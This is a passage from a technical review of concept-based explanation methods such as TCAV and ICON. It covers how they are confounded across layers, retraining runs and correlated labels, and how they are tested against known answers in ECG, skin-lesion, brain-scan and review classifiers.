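Testing a concept at one layer may give a different answer from testing it at another. Nicolson and colleagues call two directions consistent if adding one at an earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other at a later layer. They prove that this is possible only if the calculation between the layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier direction. Ordinary networks are unlikely to meet that condition because many of their layers replace negative numbers with zero. In such a layer, adding 1 to an activation of 3 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at zero.

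Tests at two layers always differ somewhat, and the directions may represent different aspects of a concept. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images that matched their "car" directions in ResNet50, the images for earlier layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars.

As a result, scores from different layers can contradict each other. In a network trained on Elements, the "cross" direction appeared to favour the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next, although the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate at both. In ResNet50, stripes favoured "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer but had no clear effect at earlier ones. For the melanoma classifier, "ruler" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another. Accuracy at those two layers differed by less than one percentage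 point, so it was no reason to prefer either result.

To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues calculated a consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class. If $p$ is the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above that of random directions, the consistency score is

$$|2(p - 0.5)| .$$

The score is 1 when all the layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. If six of eight layers are on the same side, it is 0.5. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for eight layers of ResNet50. Random signs across eight layers would average about 0.27. The layers usually agreed, but 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% of those in ResNet50 scored 0.5 or less. That is too many for an analyst to rely on a single layer, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several.

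Agreement between layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same pictures define the direction at every layer. Many of the medical concepts for the melanoma classifier had consistent scores across layers, yet Nicolson and colleagues judged their directions too unreliable to interpret. A confound in the examples, such as lesion size, can produce the same score at each layer if the network represents it throughout.

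Aslam and colleagues go further and propose testing only the penultimate layer. All inputs have the same sensitivity there, so every score is 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues left out layers like this, but Aslam and colleagues use it to calculate a single dot product instead of running every class input through the network, which cut the running time by 12–32% in their tests. They recommend using this layer's score in place of scores from any of the last five layers.

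Their evidence is a measure of agreement, 1 minus the average absolute difference between the scores at two layers. With mean-difference directions, agreement was mostly above 0.75, but some of that agreement is guaranteed. In ResNet50 and Inception v3, the step after the last convolutional block averages over positions. Because averaging is linear, a mean-difference direction from the same pictures must give the same score before and after that step. The earlier layers are a better test, and their results varied. For ResNet50 trained on everyday photographs, agreement was 0.66 one block earlier and 0.24 at the earliest layer tested. For the celebrity photographs, agreement in DenseNet121 was only 0.20 at the last layer before the averaging.

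For everyday photographs, Aslam and colleagues suggest returning to the support vector machine, because its scores agreed more across layers. That would be a good reason only if agreement showed that the directions were right. Also, as described earlier, even a slight overlap with another concept can produce a score of 1 in the penultimate layer.

### Retraining the network

A direction might be stable for one network and still depend on how that network happened to learn. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second segments of electrocardiograms. The segments came from a database of 84 recordings, each about a day long.

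They used the database's own labels to define three concepts: irregular timing between heartbeats, the share of abnormal ("ectopic") beats, and the distance in time to a change of rhythm. They tested each concept at an early, a middle and a final layer. For each of the nine combinations, they fitted 200 directions by logistic regression, using up to 300 segments with the concept and 300 for comparison. They then compared the scores with those of directions fitted to randomly labelled segments. They note that the 200 fits are not independent evidence about the model, because all come from the same trained network.

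Irregular timing is a defining feature of atrial fibrillation, so a direction for irregular timing may simply be a direction for the diagnosis, which would make a high score circular. To control for this, Jennah and colleagues refitted every direction using only segments without atrial fibrillation. They then trained four more copies of the network, changing only the starting weights and the order of the training data, and repeated the controlled analysis on each.

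The table shows the direction of each significant effect in the original network, then the number of networks with a positive, negative or non-significant effect after the control.

| Concept | Layer | Before control | After control | Five networks (+ / − / n.s.) | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicated |
| Irregular timing | Middle | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reversed |
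| Irregular timing | Final | − | + | 3 / 0 / 2 | Inconclusive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | + | + | 5 / 0 / 0 | Replicated |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | − | − | 3 / 2 / 0 | Reversed |
| Ectopic beats | Final | n.s. | + | 4 / 0 / 1 | Inconclusive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | + | + | 2 / 3 / 0 | Reversed |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | + | n.s. | 0 / 4 / 1 | Replicated |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | − | − | 2 / 2 / 1 | Reversed |

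The control changed three of the nine results. One reversed, one lost significance and one gained it. After retraining, Jennah and colleagues counted three combinations as replicated, four as reversed and two as inconclusive. But their rule for replication required a significant effect in the same direction in all five networks, and one of the three, the middle-layer result for distance to a rhythm change, was not significant in the original network. By that rule, two combinations replicated and three were inconclusive.

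All four reversed results had passed both the significance test and the confound control in the original network, so an analyst with only that network would have had no warning. The same limitation applies to the heart-failure software discussed earlier, whose developers offered its concept scores as a reason to trust it. As Jennah and colleagues point out, the study tested only one trained model.

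A reversal doesn't prove that the original score was wrong, because two networks can detect the same disease in different ways. An auditor of a particular hospital's software needs to know about the network in use, not retrained copies of it. Retraining matters for general claims, such as that networks of this type rely on irregular timing. Still, some of the individual results are questionable. The middle-layer scores for the original network suggest that more irregular timing makes the diagnosis less likely, even though irregular timing is part of how the disease is defined. Logistic regression can give weight to properties unrelated to the concept, so a misleading direction is at least as plausible as a network with such a strange rule.

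The control may also have introduced a confound. Outside atrial fibrillation, ectopic beats are a common cause of irregular timing, so most of the remaining "irregular" segments may be segments with ectopic beats. Consistent with this, the effects had the same sign in all 12 cases where both concepts had a significant effect at the same layer of the same network. The network could be responding to both concepts in the same way, or the two directions could be nearly the same. Their cosine similarity would help distinguish between these explanations.

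Jennah and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their results. They studied one architecture, one database, three concepts and five training runs, which is enough to show that reversals can happen but not how often. Their control addressed only the diagnosis, not patient characteristics or recording conditions.

Those uncontrolled properties could also produce a result that replicates in every network. All five networks learned from the same patients, and the directions came from the same pool of segments. If irregular segments came more often from older patients, every network could learn to associate age with atrial fibrillation, and every "irregular timing" direction could include age. The early-layer effect could then be positive in all five networks because of age rather than timing. Stability is necessary, because a score that changes sign with each new set of counterexamples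 supports no conclusion about the concept. But repeating the analysis cannot identify which property produces a stable score. To identify that property, the analyst has to change the concept examples or test a network whose use of the concept she already knows.

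## Removing known confounds by selecting or adjusting the examples

If an analyst suspects a particular confound and can label it in her pictures, she can choose concept examples and counterexamples so that the confound is equally common in both. Or she can keep all her pictures and use the labels to jointly estimate the effects of the concept and the confound.

### Taking every example from one class

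Analysts almost always have labels for one possible confound, the class itself. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compares methods for repairing networks that rely on a shortcut, two of which start from a direction for the shortcut. One version of the study's data has two equally large classes, with the shortcut in 98% of class B pictures and 2% of class A pictures. If an analyst compares all the pictures that have the shortcut with all those that don't, class B makes up 98% of the first set and 2% of the second. A genuine feature of class B, present in every class B picture and no class A picture, then gets a weight of 0.96 in the resulting direction, almost as much as the shortcut itself. If the analyst uses only class B pictures, that feature's weight is zero.

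This assumes that, within the class, pictures with and without the shortcut are otherwise alike. If doctors mostly put rulers beside large melanomas, a "ruler" direction made only from pictures of melanomas still includes lesion size. Ectopic beats may have caused the same problem in Jennah and colleagues' control for atrial fibrillation.

The rule can also use up data quickly. In the study's training sets of 800 pictures, each class had only 8 pictures on its rare side. If half the pictures in a class have some unrelated property, the share with that property in a random sample of 8 has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so the property can easily get a weight of 0.2 by chance.

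The two repair methods had mixed results with these directions. The first removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction, and the second retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the direction. The accuracies given here are averages of the separate accuracies for the four combinations of class and shortcut. For tissue slides, with the colour cast of each hospital's images as the shortcut, accuracy rose from 55% to 72% with the first method and 81% with the second. For blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, it rose only from 73% to about 74% with either method. Gender may be harder to capture in one direction because it shows in many features of a face, but the repair methods could also be the reason for the small gain.

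### Balancing and matching the two sets

Balancing extends the same idea to any labelled property. Suppose the analyst has 100 striped photographs, 80 of them outdoors, and 100 counterexamples, 30 of them outdoors. If she keeps 30 outdoor and 20 indoor photographs from each set, the outdoor setting has a weight of zero, but she has discarded half her photographs. To also balance on the presence of animals, she has to match the sets within four groups instead of two, and each further yes-or-no property doubles the number of groups. She loses any group that appears in only one of the sets.

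She can avoid some of this waste by computing one mean difference from the outdoor photographs and another from the indoor ones, then averaging the two. Schnoor and colleagues did this with bird species to make their reference directions. The average uses every photograph from the groups that appear in both sets, but a group with only a few pictures adds a lot of noise.

The reproducibility study also tested a repair method that retrains a network's last layer on equal numbers of pictures from all four groups. For artificial squares, the smallest group had 8 training pictures, so the balanced set had 32, and average accuracy rose only from 51% to 52%. For microscope images of ovarian follicles, the smallest group had 93 pictures, and average accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. The networks for squares had fewer pictures, and most of them also already classified their 32 pictures perfectly, so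 they had little to learn from them.

Brain researchers have had the same problem. Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, predicted drinking behaviour from brain scans, with sex and recruitment site as confounds. When they balanced the data by discarding participants, they lost 100–250 people from the training set and the prediction was no longer significant. They repeated participants from the rarer groups instead. This keeps everyone in the data but adds no information about the rarer groups, and any peculiarity of a repeated person is counted several times.

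They also tried confound regression, which subtracts from each brain measurement the part that a linear regression predicts from sex and site. Nonlinear models could sometimes still detect the confounds in the remainder, and the subtraction can also remove useful signal correlated with them. These problems are less serious for a mean-difference direction. If the effects of stripes and outdoor settings are additive, subtracting the part of the activations predicted by "outdoors" shortens the "stripes" vector without changing its direction.

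### Estimating the concepts together

The additive formula from earlier, $f_l(x) = s_0 + \sum_j z_j(x)\, s_j$, is also a regression equation, with the activations as the outcome and the labels $z_j$ as the explanatory variables. By fitting all the labels at once, the analyst can estimate the stripes vector while holding the outdoor setting fixed, without having to balance the sets. But she has to assume that the effects add and that she has labelled every property that matters.

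Correlated labels make this estimate less precise. If two labels have a correlation of $r$, the variance of each estimated vector grows by a factor of $1/(1-r^2)$. At a correlation of 0.95, reaching the same precision as with uncorrelated labels takes about ten times as many pictures. If the two properties always occur together, their vectors can't be estimated separately, however many pictures there are.

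In *ICON decomposition*, Rane and colleagues propose a method for many correlated labels and few pictures. Instead of a direction and a sensitivity for each concept, it estimates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains. It starts from a table $H$ of activations and a table $C$ of labels, with one row per picture and every column scaled to the same variance. The labels include the outcome, which is the true answer the network should give, such as "melanoma". The procedure has four steps:

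1. Partial least squares finds a weighted sum of the activations, $Hu$, and a weighted sum of the labels, $Cv$, with the largest possible covariance. Both $u$ and $v$ have length one. The vector $u$ is a concept direction, but for a blend of labels instead of a single one.
2. The method subtracts from the activations everything that $Hu$ predicts, subtracts from the labels everything that $Cv$ predicts, and repeats the first step on the remainder. Each new pair of sums is therefore uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It stops when a new pair would account for less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the two tables.
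3. For each pair, it ranks the labels by their squared weights in $v$ and adds them one at a time to a regression that predicts $Hu$. Each label gets credit only for the variance it explains beyond the labels already added.
4. It converts these credits into shares of the layer's total variance and adds them up over all the pairs. It reports the rest as unexplained, so the shares always sum to 1.

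Suppose a layer encodes a patient's sex but not income, and the two are correlated. A linear probe can still predict income from the layer better than chance by using sex. In ICON, sex has the larger weight and enters the regression first. Income then explains nothing further, so its share is about zero.

### Simulated images, skin lesions and brain scans

To test ICON against a known answer, Rane and colleagues generated artificial images of coloured shapes and trained 90 networks on them. They calculated each concept's true importance as the share of a layer's variance that changing the concept produced. Of 100 concepts, 15 affected the images. The other 85 did not, so their true importance was zero, but 60 of these were correlated with one of the 15. The researchers then gave every method the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

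The error measure runs from 0 for a perfect match with the true shares to 1 for no overlap. In the layer just before the output, the error was 0.22 for ICON and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. One layer earlier, the errors were 0.34 and 0.52. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favours ICON over probes and TCAV, because the true importance is a share of variance and the scores from probes and TCAV are not.

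It is fairer to compare how much each method's scores change as irrelevant concepts become more correlated with relevant ones. When the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance given to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes and at most 1.2 with ICON. ICON also needed less data than its closest competitor, which measures how much the explained variance drops when a regression leaves out one concept. In the layer before the output, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while the competitor needed about 5,000 to reach the same error.

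The skin-cancer test used the classifier described earlier, which was trained without the artificial microscope mark. Rane and colleagues gave it sets of test pictures in which the correlation between the mark and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always attributed less than 1% of the importance to the mark, compared with up to 12% for the linear probe, excluding the unexplained share. The researchers also trained nine classifiers on pictures with the mark in 10% to 90% of the melanomas. In the output layer, ICON's figure for the mark rose from about zero for the clean classifier to 43% for the one that relied on the mark most, so ICON can also detect a shortcut that a classifier does use.

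The method is meant for networks whose shortcuts nobody knows. One network predicted binge drinking from the brain scans of middle-aged and older adults with 60% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Sex explained about 40% of the variance in its output, more than any other concept, and the true drinking label explained almost no additional variance. The linear probe also ranked several health measures highly. To check ICON's result, the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53%. Both samples had about 6,000 people, so the drop can't be due to a smaller sample, as it might have been in the study of adolescents.

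A second network predicted people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in its output to true age and less than 1% to the other concepts together, leaving about 22% unexplained. Among concepts other than age, the probe ranked employment status first and sex second. Rane and colleagues took the top five concepts from each method, eight in all, and ran two checks:

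- They compared the network's error on people for whom a concept was unrelated to age with its error on a matched group in which the usual relation held. The average difference was at most 0.07 years for each of the six concepts they could test, and none was significant. Employment status was not among the six, because the youngest age groups contained no retired people.
- They tested whether the predicted age was still related to each concept after accounting for true age and the other seven. It was for three concepts (scan date, reaction time and drinking frequency), which were also ICON's top three after age.

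The first check found nothing for any concept, so it doesn't favour either method's list. The second supports ICON, but some agreement between them was likely because both control for true age and the probe does not. The probe probably gave employment status a high score because older people are more often retired.

### When the strongest concept takes the credit

When two concepts are correlated, the data often can't show which one accounts for the variance they share. ICON assigns that variance to the concept with the larger weight. Rane and colleagues describe this as a convention chosen to reduce false alarms, but it can hide a real but weaker cause.

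Suppose a layer has a single activation equal to $0.6A + 0.4B$, where concepts $A$ and $B$ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The activation's variance is 0.904. $A$ enters first and explains 0.846 of this, and $B$ adds only 0.058. ICON therefore attributes 94% of the variance to $A$ and 6% to $B$, although $B$'s effect is two thirds as large as $A$'s. If both effects were 0.5, whichever concept had the slightly larger weight in the sample would get 90%.

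The simulation could not reveal this problem because the 15 concepts that affected the images were independent of one another. The skin-cancer test has a similar limitation. For the classifiers that had learned to use the microscope mark, the researchers measured the mark's importance only on pictures where its correlation with melanoma was 0.30. At a correlation of 0.94, the test might have attributed most of the mark's importance to the melanoma label and made the shortcut look harmless.

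An auditor looking for dangerous shortcuts may prefer a false alarm to a miss. She can use the weights in $v$ to see which labels overlap, then repeat the third step with those labels in the opposite order. If the shares change a lot, she can't separate the concepts with her data and needs different pictures.

A second difficulty is that a concept's share of a layer's variance can differ greatly from its effect on the output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer before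 the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Ranking the two by variance would badly underestimate the hard one, even though each completely determined one of the network's answers. Training the network on the hard property first narrowed the gap, so the shares partly reflect the order of learning.

Rane and colleagues recommend following each concept through the layers instead of examining only one layer. This helps when the network encodes information early and later discards it, as with the microscope mark in the clean classifier. At the output, a share of variance does describe what the network's answers depend on, at least within the test pictures. But ICON has little advantage there. In the simulation, the competing regression method had a slightly lower output error, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

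Even at the output, the share of variance a concept explains depends on how common the concept is. Band-aids appear in 184 of the 25,331 skin photographs. Suppose a band-aid changes a classifier's output by 3, and everything else gives the output a variance of 1. Band-aids would then explain about 6% of the variance. If they appeared in half the photographs, they would explain 69%, although each band-aid would still change the output by 3.

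ICON also detects only linear relations between labels and activations. In the experiment with zeros and ones, no single entry predicts whether the sum of the four is odd. An analyst who had labels for the entries but not for their sum would therefore find no linear relation between those labels and an activation that encoded only whether the sum was odd. The variance in that activation would count as unexplained, along with the effects of any concept she had not labelled. In the skin-cancer classifiers, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer tested, and Rane and colleagues can't yet tell how much of it comes from each source.

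### Confounds without labels

A large unexplained share is a sign that something is missing from the analyst's list, but a small share doesn't show that the list is complete. A shortcut is useful to a network because it is correlated with the correct answer, and that answer is on ICON's list. Suppose a layer encoded only the microscope mark, which nobody had labelled, and the mark's correlation with melanoma in the pictures was 0.94. The melanoma label would explain 0.94², or 88%, of the variance, and the analyst would probably conclude that the network had learned to recognise melanoma.

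Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, tried to remove confounds without labelling them. They were concerned with confounds that affect both a picture and its concept labels. For example, an annotator had marked a cormorant's back as green, apparently because of the colour of the picture and its reflections. They assume that the class determines the true concept $d$, and that an unknown confound $u$ changes both the picture and the recorded label $c$:

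$$d = f(y) + \varepsilon, \qquad c = d + h(u),$$

where $y$ is the class, $\varepsilon$ is noise, and $f$ and $h$ are unknown functions. If $u$ is independent of the class, averaging the recorded labels within each class leaves $f(y)$ plus a constant. Bahadori and Heckerman therefore replace every picture's label with the average for its class, and train a network to predict these averages from the pictures. For the cormorant, this changed "green back" from 1 to 0.12. Economists use the same two-stage procedure, with a so-called instrumental variable in place of the class, to estimate the effect of one quantity on another when something unmeasured affects both.

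They tested the method on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with labels for 312 concepts. A model that first predicted the concepts and then used them to predict the species had the right species among its top five guesses 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5% with the original labels. This is weak evidence that the concepts had become purer, because a list of 312 species averages nearly identifies the species. A model trained to predict that list should get better at naming birds even if the concepts were no purer.

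They suggest using the averaged labels for TCAV as well, but this would fail for the shortcuts that worry medical auditors, because those confounds are not independent of the class. Rulers, for example, are more common beside melanomas. With only two classes, the method also can't distinguish one concept from another. Each concept has one average label for melanomas and another for other lesions, so any direction computed from these averages only separates melanomas from other lesions, whether it is named "ruler" or "irregular border".

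Another option is to have software find and label the confound. The reproducibility study tried this with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which makes a heat map of the features that influenced each decision and groups similar maps together. A person then decides whether any group reflects a shortcut. This worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. When the shortcut was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces that weren't smiling, only 6 of the 30 pictures the method picked out as having the bolder watermark did. Fully automatic grouping almost never produced usable labels. The researchers also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and doubted that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results.

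The researchers found no usable grouping by gender in the photographs of blond and non-blond people. The heat maps often grouped the photographs by background colour instead, which suggests that background colour was also correlated with hair colour in their sample. Nobody had labelled the backgrounds, so they could not measure how the repaired networks performed with and without this second confound.

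## Testing concept scores against known answers

Selecting or adjusting the examples can remove known confounds, but it doesn't show whether the resulting score is right. To check that, researchers need a case where they know the answer. They can train a network so that they know which concepts it relies on, then see whether the scores match. Or they can change only the concept in an input and measure how the output changes.

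### Pictures with captions

Kim and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they introduced TCAV. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on different versions of the pictures. In one version the caption always matched the picture. In the others, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words.

Each network could learn to use the image, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested the networks on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the image. All four networks still recognised cabs. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher when more of the training captions had been wrong.

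The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. The image concept scored high for cabs in every network, and its score for cucumbers rose with the share of wrong captions. Saliency maps did much worse. When 50 people used them to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The known answer here is only approximate because, as with the red triangles, a network can respond to something it doesn't need.

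The test was also unusually easy, because an image and its caption occupy different pixels. To find the caption directions, Kim and colleagues used pictures with all the pixels outside the caption randomly shuffled. Those examples contained no recognisable cab, even though cabs and the word "cab" always appeared together in one of the training sets. Shuffling pixels can't remove a mole's size and colour from a photograph while keeping its irregular streaks.

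### Artefacts nobody suspects

An analyst often doesn't know which shortcut to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, or identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

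To check whether a network relied on the artefact, they added the artefact to pictures the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the artefact's class. They kept networks for which more than 85% switched, and compared them with normal networks for which fewer than 10% did.

For the hand X-rays, the researchers computed TCAV scores for the artefacts and for the parts of the hand that radiologists inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints. The scores for the tag and the stripes showed which networks relied on them, but the scores for the blur did not, even though the researchers were testing for it. When they compared only the scores for parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between the normal networks and those that relied on an artefact. This doesn't prove the scores were the same, but an analyst who hadn't thought to test for a tag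 would have had little reason to suspect that a network relied on one.

The artefact scores gave no false positives for the normal networks, whereas concept directions in the test of ICON flagged a microscope mark that the network didn't use.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Half knew that the classifier might rely on an artefact. The table gives the median ratings.

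| Explanation shown | Told about artefacts? | Normal classifier | Classifier relying on an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| TCAV | No | 4 | 3 |
| None | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| None | No | 4 | 4 |

Only the informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. But the difference between the two classifiers was one point for both TCAV groups, so the warning may mainly have made people more cautious about any classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown artefacts, and reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanations.

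To evaluate TCAV, the researchers first had to find out which networks relied on the artefact, so they added it to images and checked whether the predictions changed. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on a hospital tag can run the same test, and the result is easier to interpret than a TCAV score. Concept directions would be more useful for features that an auditor can't paste into an image, such as an irregular border, but planted artefacts don't test them on such features.

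### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined what such an edit measures. Let $f(I)$ be a classifier's output for image $I$. The causal concept effect of $C$ is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\big].$$

The notation $do(C=1)$ means making the concept present while leaving all other concepts unchanged. Suppose most photographs of bicycles also show cars. The average output for "bicycle" will be higher for pictures with cars than for pictures without them, even if the classifier ignores cars. But if someone edits the cars out and the output stays the same, the causal effect of cars is zero.

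Unlike sensitivity, the causal effect doesn't depend on a concept direction, because editing the picture changes the activations directly. It also measures how much adding the concept changes the output, which a TCAV score doesn't. If the output is a probability, an effect of 0.3 means that adding the concept raises it by 30 percentage points on average.

Goyal and colleagues compared the two measures on artificial pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. Each bar was red or green, and the researchers could change its colour without changing anything else. They also used photographs of bathrooms and showers with an object pasted into some of them. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) introduced this type of picture.

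| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Red bar | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Red bar | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 1.00 |

In another version, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network learned to ignore colour, so the causal effect was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0.

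Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and class misled TCAV. This is easy to explain if the colour examples came from the biased pictures. With equally large classes, 90% of the red bars and 10% of the green ones would then be horizontal, so "horizontal" would have a weight of 0.8 in the mean-difference direction for red.

Some of the disagreement could instead arise because the causal effect here is a change in probability, while TCAV normally uses the logit. If red raised the logit from 7 to 8, the probability would rise only from 0.9991 to 0.9997. The causal effect would round to zero, yet a TCAV score of 1.0 would be correct. Measuring the edit's effect on the logit would show whether this explains the disagreement.

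A correlation in the training data, such as the one between neckties and hair colour that Aslam and colleagues relied on, is not a known answer, because a network may ignore it. The network for bars ignored a colour that matched the class 90% of the time.

Most concepts are hard to edit in ordinary photographs, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network that produces a picture from a random code, a class label and a concept label. They generated pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept label and averaged the differences in the classifier's output. The average was 0.59 for the most biased bar pictures, where the true effect was 0.58, and 0.65 for the most biased bathroom pictures, where the true effect was 0.69. A version of the method that started from real pictures was less reliable, in one case giving 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39.

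The generator learns from biased pictures too, so it might add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a random label unrelated to the pictures should have none. Their generator passed both checks, but a random label has no correlated concepts, so the second check can't show whether the generator changes correlated concepts together.

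### Restaurant reviews with one opinion changed

People can change a concept in a text by hand. For *CEBaB* (2022), Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues paid people to edit 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing the opinion about the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same. A writer might turn "excellent lobster" into "terrible lobster", or remove the lobster. This produced a collection of 15,089 texts, and five people checked each one.

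For a review $x$ and its edited version $x'$, the individual causal concept effect is the difference between the model's outputs, $f(x') - f(x)$. An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing the edited review, and its error is the average distance between its predictions and the real differences.

The researchers trained the language model BERT to predict a review's star rating. Changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars on average and human ratings by 1.84. For service, the figures were 1.42 and 0.98. An explanation of the model should report 1.42 for service, because that is how much the model's prediction changes, even if the model gives service more weight than people do.

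TCAV and most of the other methods did worse than a simple baseline. The baseline finds another real review with the opinions that the edited review should have, then takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. For this comparison, Abraham and colleagues used the sensitivity for each star rating instead of counting positive signs.

The comparison put TCAV at a disadvantage because the baseline was given the specific change to predict and TCAV was not. Turning praise for the food into criticism lowered BERT's prediction by 1.90 stars, while removing the praise lowered it by only 0.82. TCAV's sensitivity is the same for both edits, so it can't match both effects. The result shows that sensitivities predict the effect of an edit poorly, but it doesn't show how much of the error comes from confounded directions.

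Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits are only a proxy for the true counterfactual. They specify how the concepts influence one another, then have the language model GPT-4o write CVs, nurses' interviews and descriptions of symptoms from the resulting concept values. When they change a concept, they also update any concepts it influences, then regenerate the text with the same template and fictional author.

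In the CV data, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can change those too. The measured effect then includes the model's response to those changes. An auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to gender itself needs an edit that keeps education and experience the same.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The best method ranked the effects of two changes correctly about 74% of the time. ConceptSHAP, which they combined with TCAV directions, found only one of the three most influential concepts in each of their two examples. The known answers are also flawed, since human readers could find only 85% of the intended concept values in the CVs.

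### A control that learned the wrong concept

Clinical concepts are harder to edit than opinions about food. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a generator to edit them in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, and tested both it and TCAV on classifiers with known training targets.

Their generator is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. Seven numbers between 0 and 1 control how strongly the picture shows each feature on a checklist for melanoma:

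- pigment network, a mesh of brown lines
- blue-whitish veil
- vascular structures
- pigmentation
- streaks
- dots and globules
- regression structures, pale or scar-like areas where part of the lesion has faded

To audit a classifier, the researchers raise one number from 0 to 1, keep the other six numbers and the starting noise fixed, and record how much the classifier's logit changes. They repeat this with many starting noises and four sets of values for the other concepts. At first, around 80% of the generated pictures had unrealistic colours. They corrected this before the audit, which mattered because darker pictures raised the classifiers' melanoma outputs.

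They then trained control classifiers, each to detect a single concept. No expert had labelled the concepts in these photographs, so they used another network's outputs as labels. For the blue-whitish veil, the control learned to separate the quarter of the training photographs with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest. A good audit should find that this control responds most to the veil.

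Raising the vascular or pigmentation number increased the control's logit by 4.9, while raising the veil number increased it by only 1.2. The audit therefore failed under a rule that Rahman and colleagues had set in advance.

They traced the failure to the control. Veils are so rare that only 41 of 33,126 pictures had a veil label of 0.5 or more, and the median label was 0.0004. Most of the "high veil" group therefore showed no clear veil. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in the veil label, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in pigment network. The control had apparently learned some of these other differences. The generator may also have contributed, since its veil number didn't control veils well.

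TCAV passed the same test, ranking the veil first in six of eight settings, but this may not show that its direction captured the veil. The researchers had chosen its veil examples using the same faulty labels that defined the control's two groups, so the examples also had too many vascular structures. If the control had learned to detect only vascular structures, a "veil" direction that mainly contained vascular structures would still get a high score, and TCAV would appear to have found the right answer.

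### Matched controls

For a fairer test, Rahman and colleagues matched each picture labelled high for a concept with one labelled low for it. The two pictures had the same diagnosis and similar labels for the other six concepts. Labels within a pair differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations for the chosen concept and, on average, by no more than 0.158 for any other. The researchers made these pairs for the four concepts that the generator controlled best: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures. Each concept had four control classifiers, three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer.

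A simpler method, used as a baseline for the audit and TCAV, fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's logit from the concepts and colours in real pictures. Agreement in the table is the average rank correlation between the concept effects for classifiers with the same architecture but different random seeds.

| Method | Controls whose concept it found | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|
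| Generated changes | 16 of 16 | 0.883 |
| TCAV | 11 of 16 | 0.318 |
| Linear model on real pictures | 16 of 16 | 0.976 |

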